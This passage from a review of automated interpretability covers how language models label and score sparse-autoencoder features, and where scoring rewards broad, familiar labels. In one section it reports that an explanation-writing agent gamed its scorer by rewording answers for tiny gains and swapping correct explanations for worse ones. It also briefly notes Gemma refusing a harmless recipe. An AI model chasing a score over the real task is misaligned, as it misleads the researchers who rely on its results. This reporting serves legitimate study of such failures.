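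On SAE features, even the best of PRISM's five labels had no advantage in AUC. It tied with a rival method at 0.57 on GPT-2 Small and scored slightly lower on a Gemma model, 0.54 against 0.58. Researchers train SAEs to separate unrelated concepts, so there may be less for PRISM to find in their features.

PRISM lists labels as alternatives joined by "or", which suits polysemantic features but doesn't help find conditions the labels leave out. It might sort the excerpts for the "now" feature into ferries, clinics and sports fixtures, and none of the labels would mention a change of plan. Similarly, all five labels for one of the Gemma features referred to time and differed only in context. A person reading them can spot the common element, but PRISM has no step that checks whether the feature also requires another condition.

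*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the hypothesis instead of the excerpts. One language model writes a deliberately broad explanation that includes every plausible cue. Another breaks it into single conditions that a test could disprove. The system groups similar conditions and treats each group as a separate explanation. A model then rewrites each explanation for about five rounds, using a score for how well the explanation predicts the neuron's real activations.

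The rewriting raised that score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in three language models. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, for example, it rose from 0.517 to 0.619. The baseline was the same system without the rewriting step, so the gain measures the value of feedback, not of splitting the hypothesis. The rewriting also directly targets the score used to evaluate it.

Splitting could even harm the description of a compositional feature. It would separate "the word 'now'" from "a change of plan", and if the two conditions landed in different groups, the system would treat each as activating the neuron on its own. Feedback might fix this, since neither condition alone predicts the activations well and the rewriting model could add the missing one back. Liu and colleagues report finding between two and six groups per neuron on average, but this count doesn't show whether any of these neurons needed two conditions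 at once.

### Propose, test and revise

A system that writes its own test texts can check directly for a missing condition. InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, starts with a one-shot explanation of an SAE feature. For each hypothesis, a language model writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. The system runs them through the network and scores the hypothesis on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. The model then uses the weakest scores to propose a revision, for up to four rounds.

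One feature had the one-shot label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". All four revisions added that the text had to be informal French. The original label gave the subject of the excerpts but not their language, although it scored 0.89 on detection. Any English texts the model wrote to fit such a label would have had little chance of activating the feature, and the texts written for the original label activated it no more than the controls did.

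The revised labels still mention technology, and the published scores don't show whether the feature requires it. None of the five candidate labels was simply "informal French" or "French". To check all three conditions, a researcher would need eight kinds of text, covering every combination of French or English, informal or formal, and about computers or something else, such as cooking. Each further condition would double the number. If informal French about cooking activated the feature as strongly as informal French about computers, the revised labels would still be wrong to include technology, even though they corrected an earlier mistake.

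The scores were also unstable. Two of the revisions were almost the same, both describing the feature as a detector of informal French in discussions of technology. The matching texts activated the feature much more than the controls did for one revision, but less than the controls did for the other. The system writes new texts for each hypothesis, so it can test two nearly identical labels on quite different texts.

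Revision can also add conditions that the evidence doesn't support. For another feature, the one-shot label was "Terms related to medical research and methodologies". The four revised labels mentioned terms from pharmacology and geometry, then compound words, then occasional Spanish word forms, and all ranked below the original. InterpAgent flagged this feature as polysemantic because an unrelated hypothesis, "Coding snippets and equations", did about as well as the medical one.

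Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised hypothesis ranked above the one-shot label for 63.5 percent of features when GPT-4o mini was the explainer, 79.2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. They conclude that revision consistently improves on one-shot explanations. But each one-shot label was ranked against up to four revisions. With four revisions and a random ranking, a revision would come first 80 percent of the time.

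Their breakdown by round shows how often each candidate ranked first. Random ranking would put about 20 percent in every column.

| Explainer and layer | Features | One-shot label | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
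| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

With Claude, a revision came first for 50 of the 60 features, and chance would predict 48, or 80 percent. Later revisions won slightly more often than earlier ones, by four features at most. Gemini's results are also close to chance. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won far more often than any single revision, so a typical revision seems to have been worse than the label it was meant to improve. If the system stopped before four revisions for some features, the chance figure would be slightly below 80 percent, but not nearly low enough to change the result for GPT-4o mini.

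Revision can still be useful despite these figures. The French case is a real correction, and a researcher who keeps the best of five candidates will usually end up with a better-scoring label than the first one. A fairer comparison would rank the four revisions against four additional one-shot labels, to show whether testing and revising produces better candidates than simply asking again. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the method depends on the model's ability to write informative tests, which is generally weaker for abstract or context-dependent features. Many compositional features are of this kind.

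The extra labels would be cheap. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent made 13 model calls and cost about 0.6 cents per feature, compared with 0.02 cents for a one-shot explanation. For the same money, a researcher could generate around 30 one-shot labels per feature and test them all against the same texts, including some that match only part of each description.

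## Features whose boundaries match no ordinary concept

An unnamed feature is one that matches no existing word or short phrase. Writers who call a feature "alien" mean at least this, but a feature can lack a name for several reasons. It may be close to a familiar concept but cover a different set of cases. It may be easier to recognize by its effect on the network's next words than by the text that activates it. Or it may have no short description at all. An explainer that had good evidence and used it well would fail only on this last kind.

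### Close to a familiar concept

Suppose a feature is active on the name of every month except May, and also on "spring", "summer", "autumn" and "winter". An explainer would probably label it "months". The exact description is easy to write, but only someone who has checked May and the seasons would know it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measure this kind of mismatch by treating a concept as a set of inputs. The human concept *C* contains every input the word applies to, and the feature's set *θ* contains every input that activates it. Their symmetric difference is

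*C* Δ *θ* = (*C* \ *θ*) ∪ (*θ* \ *C*),

which collects the inputs that belong to one set but not the other. In the example, *C* \ *θ* contains May and *θ* \ *C* contains the four seasons, so the symmetric difference has five members. With real data, each member counts in proportion to how common it is.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for features that match letters of the alphabet. They used 36 SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B and about 169,000 tokens with known first letters. For each of the 936 pairs of an SAE and a letter, they took the features active on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with that letter and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

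The chosen feature approximately matched the letter in only 5 percent of the pairings. In 55 percent, it covered almost all of the letter's tokens (median recall 0.97) but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as begin with the letter. If 1,000 tokens begin with a letter, such a feature is active on 2,700 tokens, and 970 of those begin with the letter. The symmetric difference then contains 30 missed tokens and 1,730 extra ones, for a total of 1,760, which is more than the 1,000 tokens that begin with the letter.

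The selection rule favors broad features because it excludes any that cover less than 70 percent of the tokens that begin with the letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test using the feature with the highest F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's tokens that begin with the letter) and recall (the share of the letter's tokens that the feature covers). The match rate was still 5 percent.

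The extra tokens tended to have the letter a little later. The features for "b" were also active on "getBean" and "listBox", for instance. Each letter's features covered 25 to 90 percent of the tokens with that letter in second place but not first, compared with 3 to 27 percent of the tokens with it in neither place. The missed tokens were mostly foreign words, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". Zhang and colleagues summarize the concept as roughly "the letter near the start", a simple idea that English has no word for.

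No simple description fitted well, either. Zhang and colleagues tried "starts with the letter", "contains the letter", two intermediate versions and a rule written by a language model. Each had a median F1 between 0.55 and 0.65 over the whole vocabulary.

The problem did not show up in ordinary held-out scores. One rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample contained equal numbers of tokens that activate the feature and tokens that don't, whereas in the whole vocabulary the tokens that don't activate a feature usually far outnumber those that do.

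Suppose a feature is active on 5,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a rule accepts 90 percent of those and 7 percent of the rest. In a sample of 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, the rule wrongly accepts only seven, and its F1 is 0.91. In the whole vocabulary it wrongly accepts 6,650 tokens, more than the 5,000 on which the feature is active, and its F1 falls to 0.56. Being too broad therefore hardly lowers a description's F1 on a balanced sample. On such samples, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and "starts with the letter" scored 0.56, but this advantage disappeared on the whole vocabulary.

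The experiment covers one small network and a concept that people chose. Gemma may make little use of exact first letters, in which case its features could match other concepts better.

### Recognizable by their effects

A set of activating inputs also doesn't show what a feature does. That information let the explainer interpret EleutherAI's feature for function words and punctuation.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was activated mostly by text about competition in business and finance, and that made the network more likely to write about war. Together, the activating text and this effect suggest the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". An explainer given only the activating text would probably produce the familiar label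 "business competition", which leaves out the connection to war.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two cheap ways to describe a feature by its output. Vocabulary projection relies on the step in which a network turns its final activations into a score for every token. It applies the same step to the feature's direction *v*:

*w* = *W*ᵤ · LayerNorm(*v*),

where LayerNorm is the network's final rescaling and *W*ᵤ is the matrix that produces the scores. The largest entries of *w* belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most. The other method, token change, sets the feature to a high value while the network reads 32 random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, an explainer reads the resulting list of tokens and writes a description.

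Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions by having the network continue prompts such as "I think" while they amplified the feature, and again while amplifying each of two random features. A language model then chose which of the three sets of text fitted the description. Output-based descriptions generally did better on this test, while descriptions based on excerpts did better at predicting which sentences activate the feature, often by large margins. Combining the two kinds of description usually worked best on both tests. The usual scores, such as detection, would not show the benefit of describing outputs, since they only measure how well a description predicts where a feature is active.

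Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features, and for 23 the output-based one expressed a more general version of the same idea. For another 23, the two covered different aspects that made sense together, and for the remaining 13 they had no clear relation. An explainer that read only excerpts would therefore have missed a separate aspect of about a third of these features. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the share among all features could be quite different.

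Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that output-based methods can still describe only what tokens in the network's vocabulary can express, and that these methods may struggle with features that track a token's position.

### Active on much of the text

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, which are hard to label from excerpts. Most SAE features are rarely active, but dense features are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, so their excerpts can contain almost anything. Some researchers suspected that dense features were by-products of SAE training.

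Sun and colleagues erased the part of the activations that the dense features represent in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features than the original. When they instead erased the part represented by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still learned many dense features. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the network.

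Sun and colleagues relied mostly on measurements to find out what these features do. To find features that track position, they correlated the strength of each feature's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text, across 5,000 long passages. Some features clearly tracked one of these distances. Those that tracked the distance from the start of a paragraph ignored artificially inserted line breaks. This distance is a simple idea, but an explainer can't infer that a feature tracks it if the excerpts don't show where the paragraph began.

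Other dense features had little direct effect on which token came next, but removing one of them greatly changed the entropy of the network's predictions, which is low when one token is much likelier than the rest and high when many are about equally likely. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze a step that rescales the activations. They concluded that the feature regulates the network's confidence through that step. Neither excerpts nor a list of promoted tokens would have revealed this, since such features mostly promote tokens that barely appeared in training.

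In early layers, many dense features were active on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. No single part of speech predicted these features well enough, but the combined group predicted many of them with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. Sun and colleagues called the words in this group "meaningful words". Linguists call them content words, a term that everyday grammar lessons seldom mention.

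In a layer near the output, some dense features promoted or suppressed tokens beginning with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues found them by projecting features onto the vocabulary and keeping those for which at least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens began with the same letter. These made up 20 percent of the dense features in that layer.

The best candidates for an alien feature came in pairs, and the subject each feature was active on changed from one text to the next. In one text, the first feature of a pair was active on facts about casinos and the second on the search for a buyer. In another text, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference.

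Sun and colleagues amplified one feature of a pair at a time and had a language model judge which feature's excerpts the network's continuation resembled. In the 11 most responsive pairs, the judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the excerpts came from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. The features may mark which topic is current without having a fixed topic of their own, although they might instead represent a general property too abstract to recognize. The label "casinos" would fit one of them in one document but in very few others.

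Sun and colleagues say they explained less than half of the dense features, and all the ones they did explain had fairly short descriptions. This is to be expected, because researchers show that a feature has a function by describing the function. A feature with no short description would remain unexplained, and researchers couldn't distinguish it from one that nobody had yet studied in the right way.

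### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words when existing ones are misleading. One of their examples is what researchers named the "sentiment neuron", whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version of sentiment its own word, such as "sentiment-M", to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

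People can sometimes learn unfamiliar concepts from a machine. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts new to human players from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

To give a language model a new word, researchers add a token to its vocabulary along with an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. They then write prompts that use the word, such as "Give me a *w* answer", and pair each prompt with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding *E*, so that the model favors the first kind of response:

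min over *E* of the average loss *L*(prompt, chosen response, rejected response).

Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Hewitt and colleagues first used this method to teach human concepts to the model Gemma. Gemma never gave answers as long as they requested until they used a new word, and then it often did. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number. A word trained to mean "different from the earlier answers" made its guesses much more varied.

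Only one test carried a concept from machine to human. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe under the "not" prompt, and refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers. The test reveals something about Gemma's standards, but the researchers chose the model's own idea of a good answer as the concept in advance, rather than starting from an unexplained feature.

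In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more fully on seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and short answers. On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's normal behavior and the training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant and put its answer into the prompt in place of the word. These descriptions closed 83 percent on average, so ordinary English captured most of what the words had taught the model. The best single synonym closed only 39 percent.

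After learning a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed a strange synonym for it, "lack." Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An explainer could use one in a label that other language models follow correctly but human readers misunderstand.

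A coined word has the opposite problem, because it helps only those who have learned it. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues (2024), which found that replacing one word in a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation quality on average. A scorer would probably struggle with a coined label unless someone trained it on the word first.

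In their original proposal for new words, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue that people still need terms short enough to reuse and combine, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". An unnamed feature may therefore take a paragraph to describe today and get its own word later, once enough people want to talk about it.

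### Mixtures or broad ideas

A polysemantic feature can seem to have no name because it responds to a mixture of things that no single label covers. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a 2026 essay that Zhang and colleagues cite, Nick Cammarata argues instead that neurons that look mixed often detect a single coherent pattern. The neuron for cats and cars might, for instance, detect two round shapes side by side above a horizontal line.

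Whether a feature looks mixed depends partly on the words available. French has separate verbs for knowing a fact and knowing a person, so a French speaker might think a feature for the English verb "know" combines two ideas. Similarly, the "b" features look like mixtures to someone who only has concepts for first letters, but fairly coherent to someone who thinks of "b near the start".

Mu and Andreas's neuron for vertical rails gives the coherent view some support, although they judged almost a third of their sample to be polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the neurons in one type of layer are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's, and that some descriptions of a network in terms of neurons are interpretable. This weakens the case for dismissing neurons as jumbles of unrelated ideas, but it doesn't show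 that each neuron detects a single idea, since a neuron could be rarely active and still respond to both cats and cars.

A theme is also easy to invent afterwards. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 pairs of SAE features that were often active together, and wrote a rule for the tokens that activated both features in each pair. A language model judged whether each set of shared tokens captured what the two features had in common. It answered yes for 38 percent of the sets that had an accurate rule and 37 percent of the others, so its approval did not help predict whether a rule was accurate.

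A better test of a proposed theme is whether it predicts new cases. If the cat-and-car neuron detects two round shapes above a line, it should also respond to a suitably drawn owl or a pair of dials on a radio. If it doesn't, the neuron probably responds to a mixture of unrelated things, or the theme is wrong.

### Unlabeled does not mean alien

A language model wrote a rule for 79 percent of a random sample of Zhang and colleagues' SAE features, but only 26 percent passed a test on held-out tokens. The failure rate does not measure how many features match no ordinary concept, because the explainer, the SAE or the examples may have caused some of the failures.

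Explainers can fail on very simple concepts. One of the new words that Hewitt and colleagues trained made Gemma use "like" far more often than usual. The new word closed the whole gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, but Gemma's own description of it closed only 32 percent of that gap. Anyone who counted the words in the answers could have described the concept in a few English words.

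The SAE itself can create odd boundaries. Its features cannot take negative values, so it may need two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. Sun and colleagues found that most of the very dense features came in such opposite pairs. An explainer given data on one feature of a pair gets information about only one direction of the quantity.

The boundaries also depend on how many features the SAE allows to be active at once. In one of the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues examined, with about 40 active features per token, 35 percent of a letter's tokens activated a feature for part of the letter, such as "st", but not the main features for the letter itself. With 160 active features, this happened on only 4 percent of the tokens. With 640, the main feature for a letter activated on at least half the tokens of about nine letters. The same network could therefore yield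 letter features with many gaps, features with few gaps, or features that mix several letters. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a replication of Anthropic's work with public SAEs, also reports unusual activation patterns and difficulty telling features with similar themes apart.

Sometimes there are no examples of text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never active, and used vocabulary projection and token change to write text that might activate them. They succeeded with 62 percent of the features in one part of the network and 9 percent in another. In 73 percent of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. These results show that the original collection of text was too limited to judge these features, though activity on one isolated token doesn't prove that a feature means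 anything.

To support a stronger claim that a feature is alien, researchers would need to show that it reappears in SAEs with different settings and affects the network consistently. They would also need to show that several explainers, and people, could not explain it after seeing both its excerpts and its effects. The dense features that Sun and colleagues could not explain meet part of this standard, since the erasure test suggests that dense features as a group come from the network. But Sun and colleagues suspect that some of these unexplained features are noisy combinations of ordinary ones, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell which.

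## How scoring rewards broad and familiar descriptions

Researchers often generate several candidate descriptions and keep the one with the highest score, so an accurate description from the explainer may never become the label. If scoring favors broad and common phrases, this selection produces familiar labels even when the explainer has no bias toward them.

The scorer has to apply each description to new text, which is easy with one like "month names". A description with two conditions and an exception requires several judgments about every passage, and a mistake in any of them lowers the score. An exact description therefore scores higher than a simple one only if its precision gains more points than these mistakes lose.

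### Why a broad label can outscore an exact one

The value of precision depends on which inactive passages are in the test. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test contains 100 activating passages and 100 inactive ones chosen at random, and only one of the inactive passages happens to contain "stop". The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects. The label "the word 'stop'" then scores

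(100% + 99%) / 2 = 99.5%.

The exact description would score 100 percent if the scorer applied it perfectly. If the scorer wrongly rejects four activating passages because of the extra condition, the score is

(96% + 100%) / 2 = 98%,

and the broad label wins. If every inactive passage contained "stop" in some other context, such as "the bus stop", the broad label would score 50 percent. The exact one would still score 98 percent, provided the scorer rejected all the inactive passages.

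EleutherAI warned in 2024 that random inactive text is a weak test of precision, and that this weakness matters more as features become rarer and more specific. It also tested explanations by having a language model write ten texts to fit each one. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, the texts did not activate the feature. Some of those explanations may have left out a necessary condition, although the model may also have written poor examples.

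Scoring favors descriptions that are easy to apply and cover most of the activating text. Common phrases often have both properties, but a strange list of words can too. In the "buffer" example from Paulo and colleagues, the odd mixture that included Buffy outscored the ordinary concept of a buffer.

### Expert descriptions that scored worse than automatic ones

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared automatic and human explanations in a project for the fall 2025 cohort of SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. They began with labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, generated with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard pipeline. They wanted an explanation to take one or two sentences, cover most of the feature's activations, remain accurate on edge cases, set clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the network's output.

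By these criteria, 19 of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the activating text when the feature was mainly about the output. Three were unclear or too long, and two were false. One false label was "short substrings", for a feature that was active on tokens ending in "u". The standard pipeline can also produce labels that are too detailed. One long label used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, when the pattern was "temporal information in formal event announcements".

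They then built an agent that could examine weak activations, write its own test sentences, amplify a feature and score its drafts. For 27 features, they compared the agent's explanations with Delphi's and with those of expert interpretability researchers, who tested prompts and amplified features on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic explanations and did the scoring.

The comparison used detection, fuzzing and an embedding score. The embedding score represents the explanation and each passage as lists of numbers, and measures how well the similarity between the explanation and each passage separates activating passages from inactive ones.

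| Explanations by | Average | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.6% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 81.6% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 83.8% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

On detection, the human experts' explanations scored 27 points below Delphi's and only 8 points above guessing. On the embedding score, the gap between the two was less than 2 points. The experts' explanations apparently described roughly the right text, and most of their shortfall came from the two tests where a language model had to apply them as rules.

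For example, Delphi's label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection, while the human explanation scored 59 percent. According to the human explanation, the feature was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the human explanation. A scorer that applied both correctly would accept at least as many activating passages with the human explanation, so that explanation could lose points only on inactive passages containing "thus far" or "to date". If half of the test passages were inactive, at least 77 percent of those would have to contain one of these phrases to explain a drop of 38.5 points. Ordinary text would not plausibly contain them that often, so the scorer must have misapplied the human explanation.

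A correct statement about a feature's output also earns little credit on detection. A human expert wrote that one feature anticipated a next token related to applications. This scored 55 percent, while Delphi's description of the text that activated the feature scored 85.5 percent.

### Precise sentences or messy features

Parkhamchuk and Payne offer two explanations for these results. The scorer may penalize the qualifications that make an explanation accurate, or many SAE features may be too messy for any single sentence to describe well. They favor the second explanation but call the evidence weak.

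They begin their case for messy features with the weaker activations, which make up more than 98 percent of the total. The strongest activations often suggest a clean pattern, but the weaker ones look different and much noisier. A sentence describing them needs many qualifications, and if part of the activity follows no pattern, even a perfect scorer could not predict that part.

They also grouped the features by the share of total activation that fell on the most common token. The best explanation of each feature scored 91.6 percent on average where that share was at least half, and 76.7 percent where it was below a tenth. Similarly, the broad label "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95 percent on detection for one feature, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39 percent for another. So the score depends on the feature as well as the style of the explanation.

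But messy features should lower everyone's scores. They may explain why the best scores fall, but not why the human explanations did worse than Delphi's even on features that were easy to describe. Where one token accounted for at least half of the activation, the human explanations averaged 70.0 percent and Delphi's averaged 89.5. The gap was slightly smaller for the most diffuse features, 59.5 against 76.2.

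*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the usual scores mix the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the feature, and proposes measures that don't require a written explanation. If a feature looked coherent on such a measure but a careful explanation of it still scored poorly, the problem would more likely lie with the scorer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines remained competitive with a trained SAE on four evaluation metrics, so a good score is weak evidence that training found a meaningful feature.

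The agent's behavior is more direct evidence of selection by the scorer. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, it increasingly wrote explanations in Delphi's style, because those scored well. For one feature, it tested four theories and then reworded its answer 45 times for a 2 percent gain, without investigating further. In several runs, it replaced a correct explanation with a worse one. It also rarely amplified features to see their effects, since the results didn't improve its score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent.

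The comparison has serious limits. It covers 27 features from one layer of a small model, and a stronger scorer than Claude Haiku 4.5 might handle long sentences better. Parkhamchuk and Payne also judged the explanations' quality themselves, using criteria that the human explanations were written to satisfy. Independent researchers could ask people to use each version to predict where a feature is active. If people also did better with Delphi's labels, the problem would be the experts' sentences rather than the scorer.

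### Inactive passages that almost fit

A broad label is less likely to score well when the inactive passages closely resemble the active ones. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select inactive sentences that are similar to text that activates the feature. For the "stop" feature, these might include "they stop at noon", which random sampling would rarely select. They report that this kind of test exposes biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad.

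Ma and colleagues also replaced the single loose sentence with a structured explanation made of components, and they used a procedure that explores and refines explanations along the branches of a tree. Both changes improved the explanations. The structured format could plausibly help with the "so far" feature, because a scorer could check three short phrases separately instead of interpreting one complicated sentence.

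Researchers can also choose inactive passages that activate other features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 random inactive passages, and separately on up to 50 that activate a feature with a similar direction. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests the other's. Reporting the two results separately shows how much of a score depends on inactive passages that are easy to rule out.

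*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) shows that one short label may fit many different features. Researchers had labeled 722 features by hand using only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features in 18 layers. According to their notes, some of these features were active in algebra and others in scientific text or in particular positions in a sentence, but the label omitted these differences.

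People wrote these labels, so reusing short, familiar phrases is not unique to language models. Some of the repetition may be accurate, since several layers can carry the same information about plurals. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but did not test this.

He proposes a discrimination score, which compares a feature *f* with *k* others that are active on similar text. For each other feature *g*, the test uses pairs of passages, one (*t*⁺) that activates only *f* and one (*t*⁻) that activates only *g*. If *J* is the scorer's estimate of how likely a passage is to activate *f*, given the explanation, the score is

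*S* = (1/*k*) × Σ over *g* of P[*J*(*t*⁺) > *J*(*t*⁻)].

If two features are both active on plural nouns, one in algebra and the other in recipes, "plural nouns" would score about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" could score close to 1 for the algebra feature. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the method needs about 32 times as many scorer calls as an ordinary detection score. McCann did not run it on machine-written explanations.

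His proposal that needs less compute divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label, which would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. The penalty counts only identical labels, so an explainer could avoid it by writing "nouns in the plural", which adds no information.

### When the explanation hardly affects the answer

An accurate but unusual description has no advantage if the scorer can answer without it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in tests of explanations for text classifiers, which assign texts to categories such as professions or emotions. A language model had to predict a classifier's answers, with or without explanations of how the classifier worked.

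The classifier had been right on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true category would score 0.5. Yet simulators that received only a description of the task and the category names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a simulator that matched every correct answer would also have to match 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes to reach 0.7. The simulators could evidently predict many of these mistakes from their own knowledge of the task.

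Explanations raised scores only slightly for three of the four simulators, and the pattern reversed for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist category with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another used "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the category. Both methods scored 0.712 on average.

Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1" so that simulators could not rely on the names. They then added a dummy explanation that only revealed the hidden names, for example by associating "surgeon" with its numbered class. This explanation scored higher than every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier reached its decisions.

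These results don't transfer directly to SAE features. A simulator can often guess a person's profession from a biography without an explanation, but a scorer has no similar way to guess whether an unknown feature is active. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use step-by-step reasoning. Explanations helped most clearly with subtle, easily confused emotions, which suggests that they matter more when the simulator cannot solve the task without them.

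In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for shortcuts in tests of SAE features. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests used 17-token passages, and in 91.3 percent of the activating passages, the ninth token had the strongest activation. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 across 500 random features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had served as scorers.

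The stored data do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. When he instead assumed random marks on the inactive passages, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880. There is also little sign that the scorers used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases (16 for each scorer) where it was wrong.

Chen's other tests suggest that scorers do use explanations of SAE features. He cut passages at random points to remove the clue about position, then asked Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to predict the activations. Across 49 features, Jev's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real values when it was given the correct explanations and 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

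Simulation scores can also reward a description that identifies only the topic of a passage. A prediction that gives every token in a passage the same value can score as high as η, where η² is the share of the variation in activations that lies between passages rather than within them. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 data, Chen found that predicting each passage's true average activation scored 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions scored 0.160. An explainer would not have access to the true averages, but the result shows that predictions based on the right topic could earn a competitive score without identifying which words mattered.

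### Luck in the score

Small differences in score between explanations may not mean much. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how scores changed when they varied the source of the text, the random selection of activating examples, the explainer or the wording of the explanation, one at a time. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and kept Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout.

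Their main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation,

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features).

An ICC near 1 means that each feature keeps about the same score when the pipeline changes, and an ICC below 0.5 means that reliability is poor. When only the random examples changed, detection had an ICC of 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and simulation had an ICC slightly below zero on both models. The choice of random examples accounted for 59 percent of the total variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 percent. The pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the type of SAE across all four scoring methods and both models.

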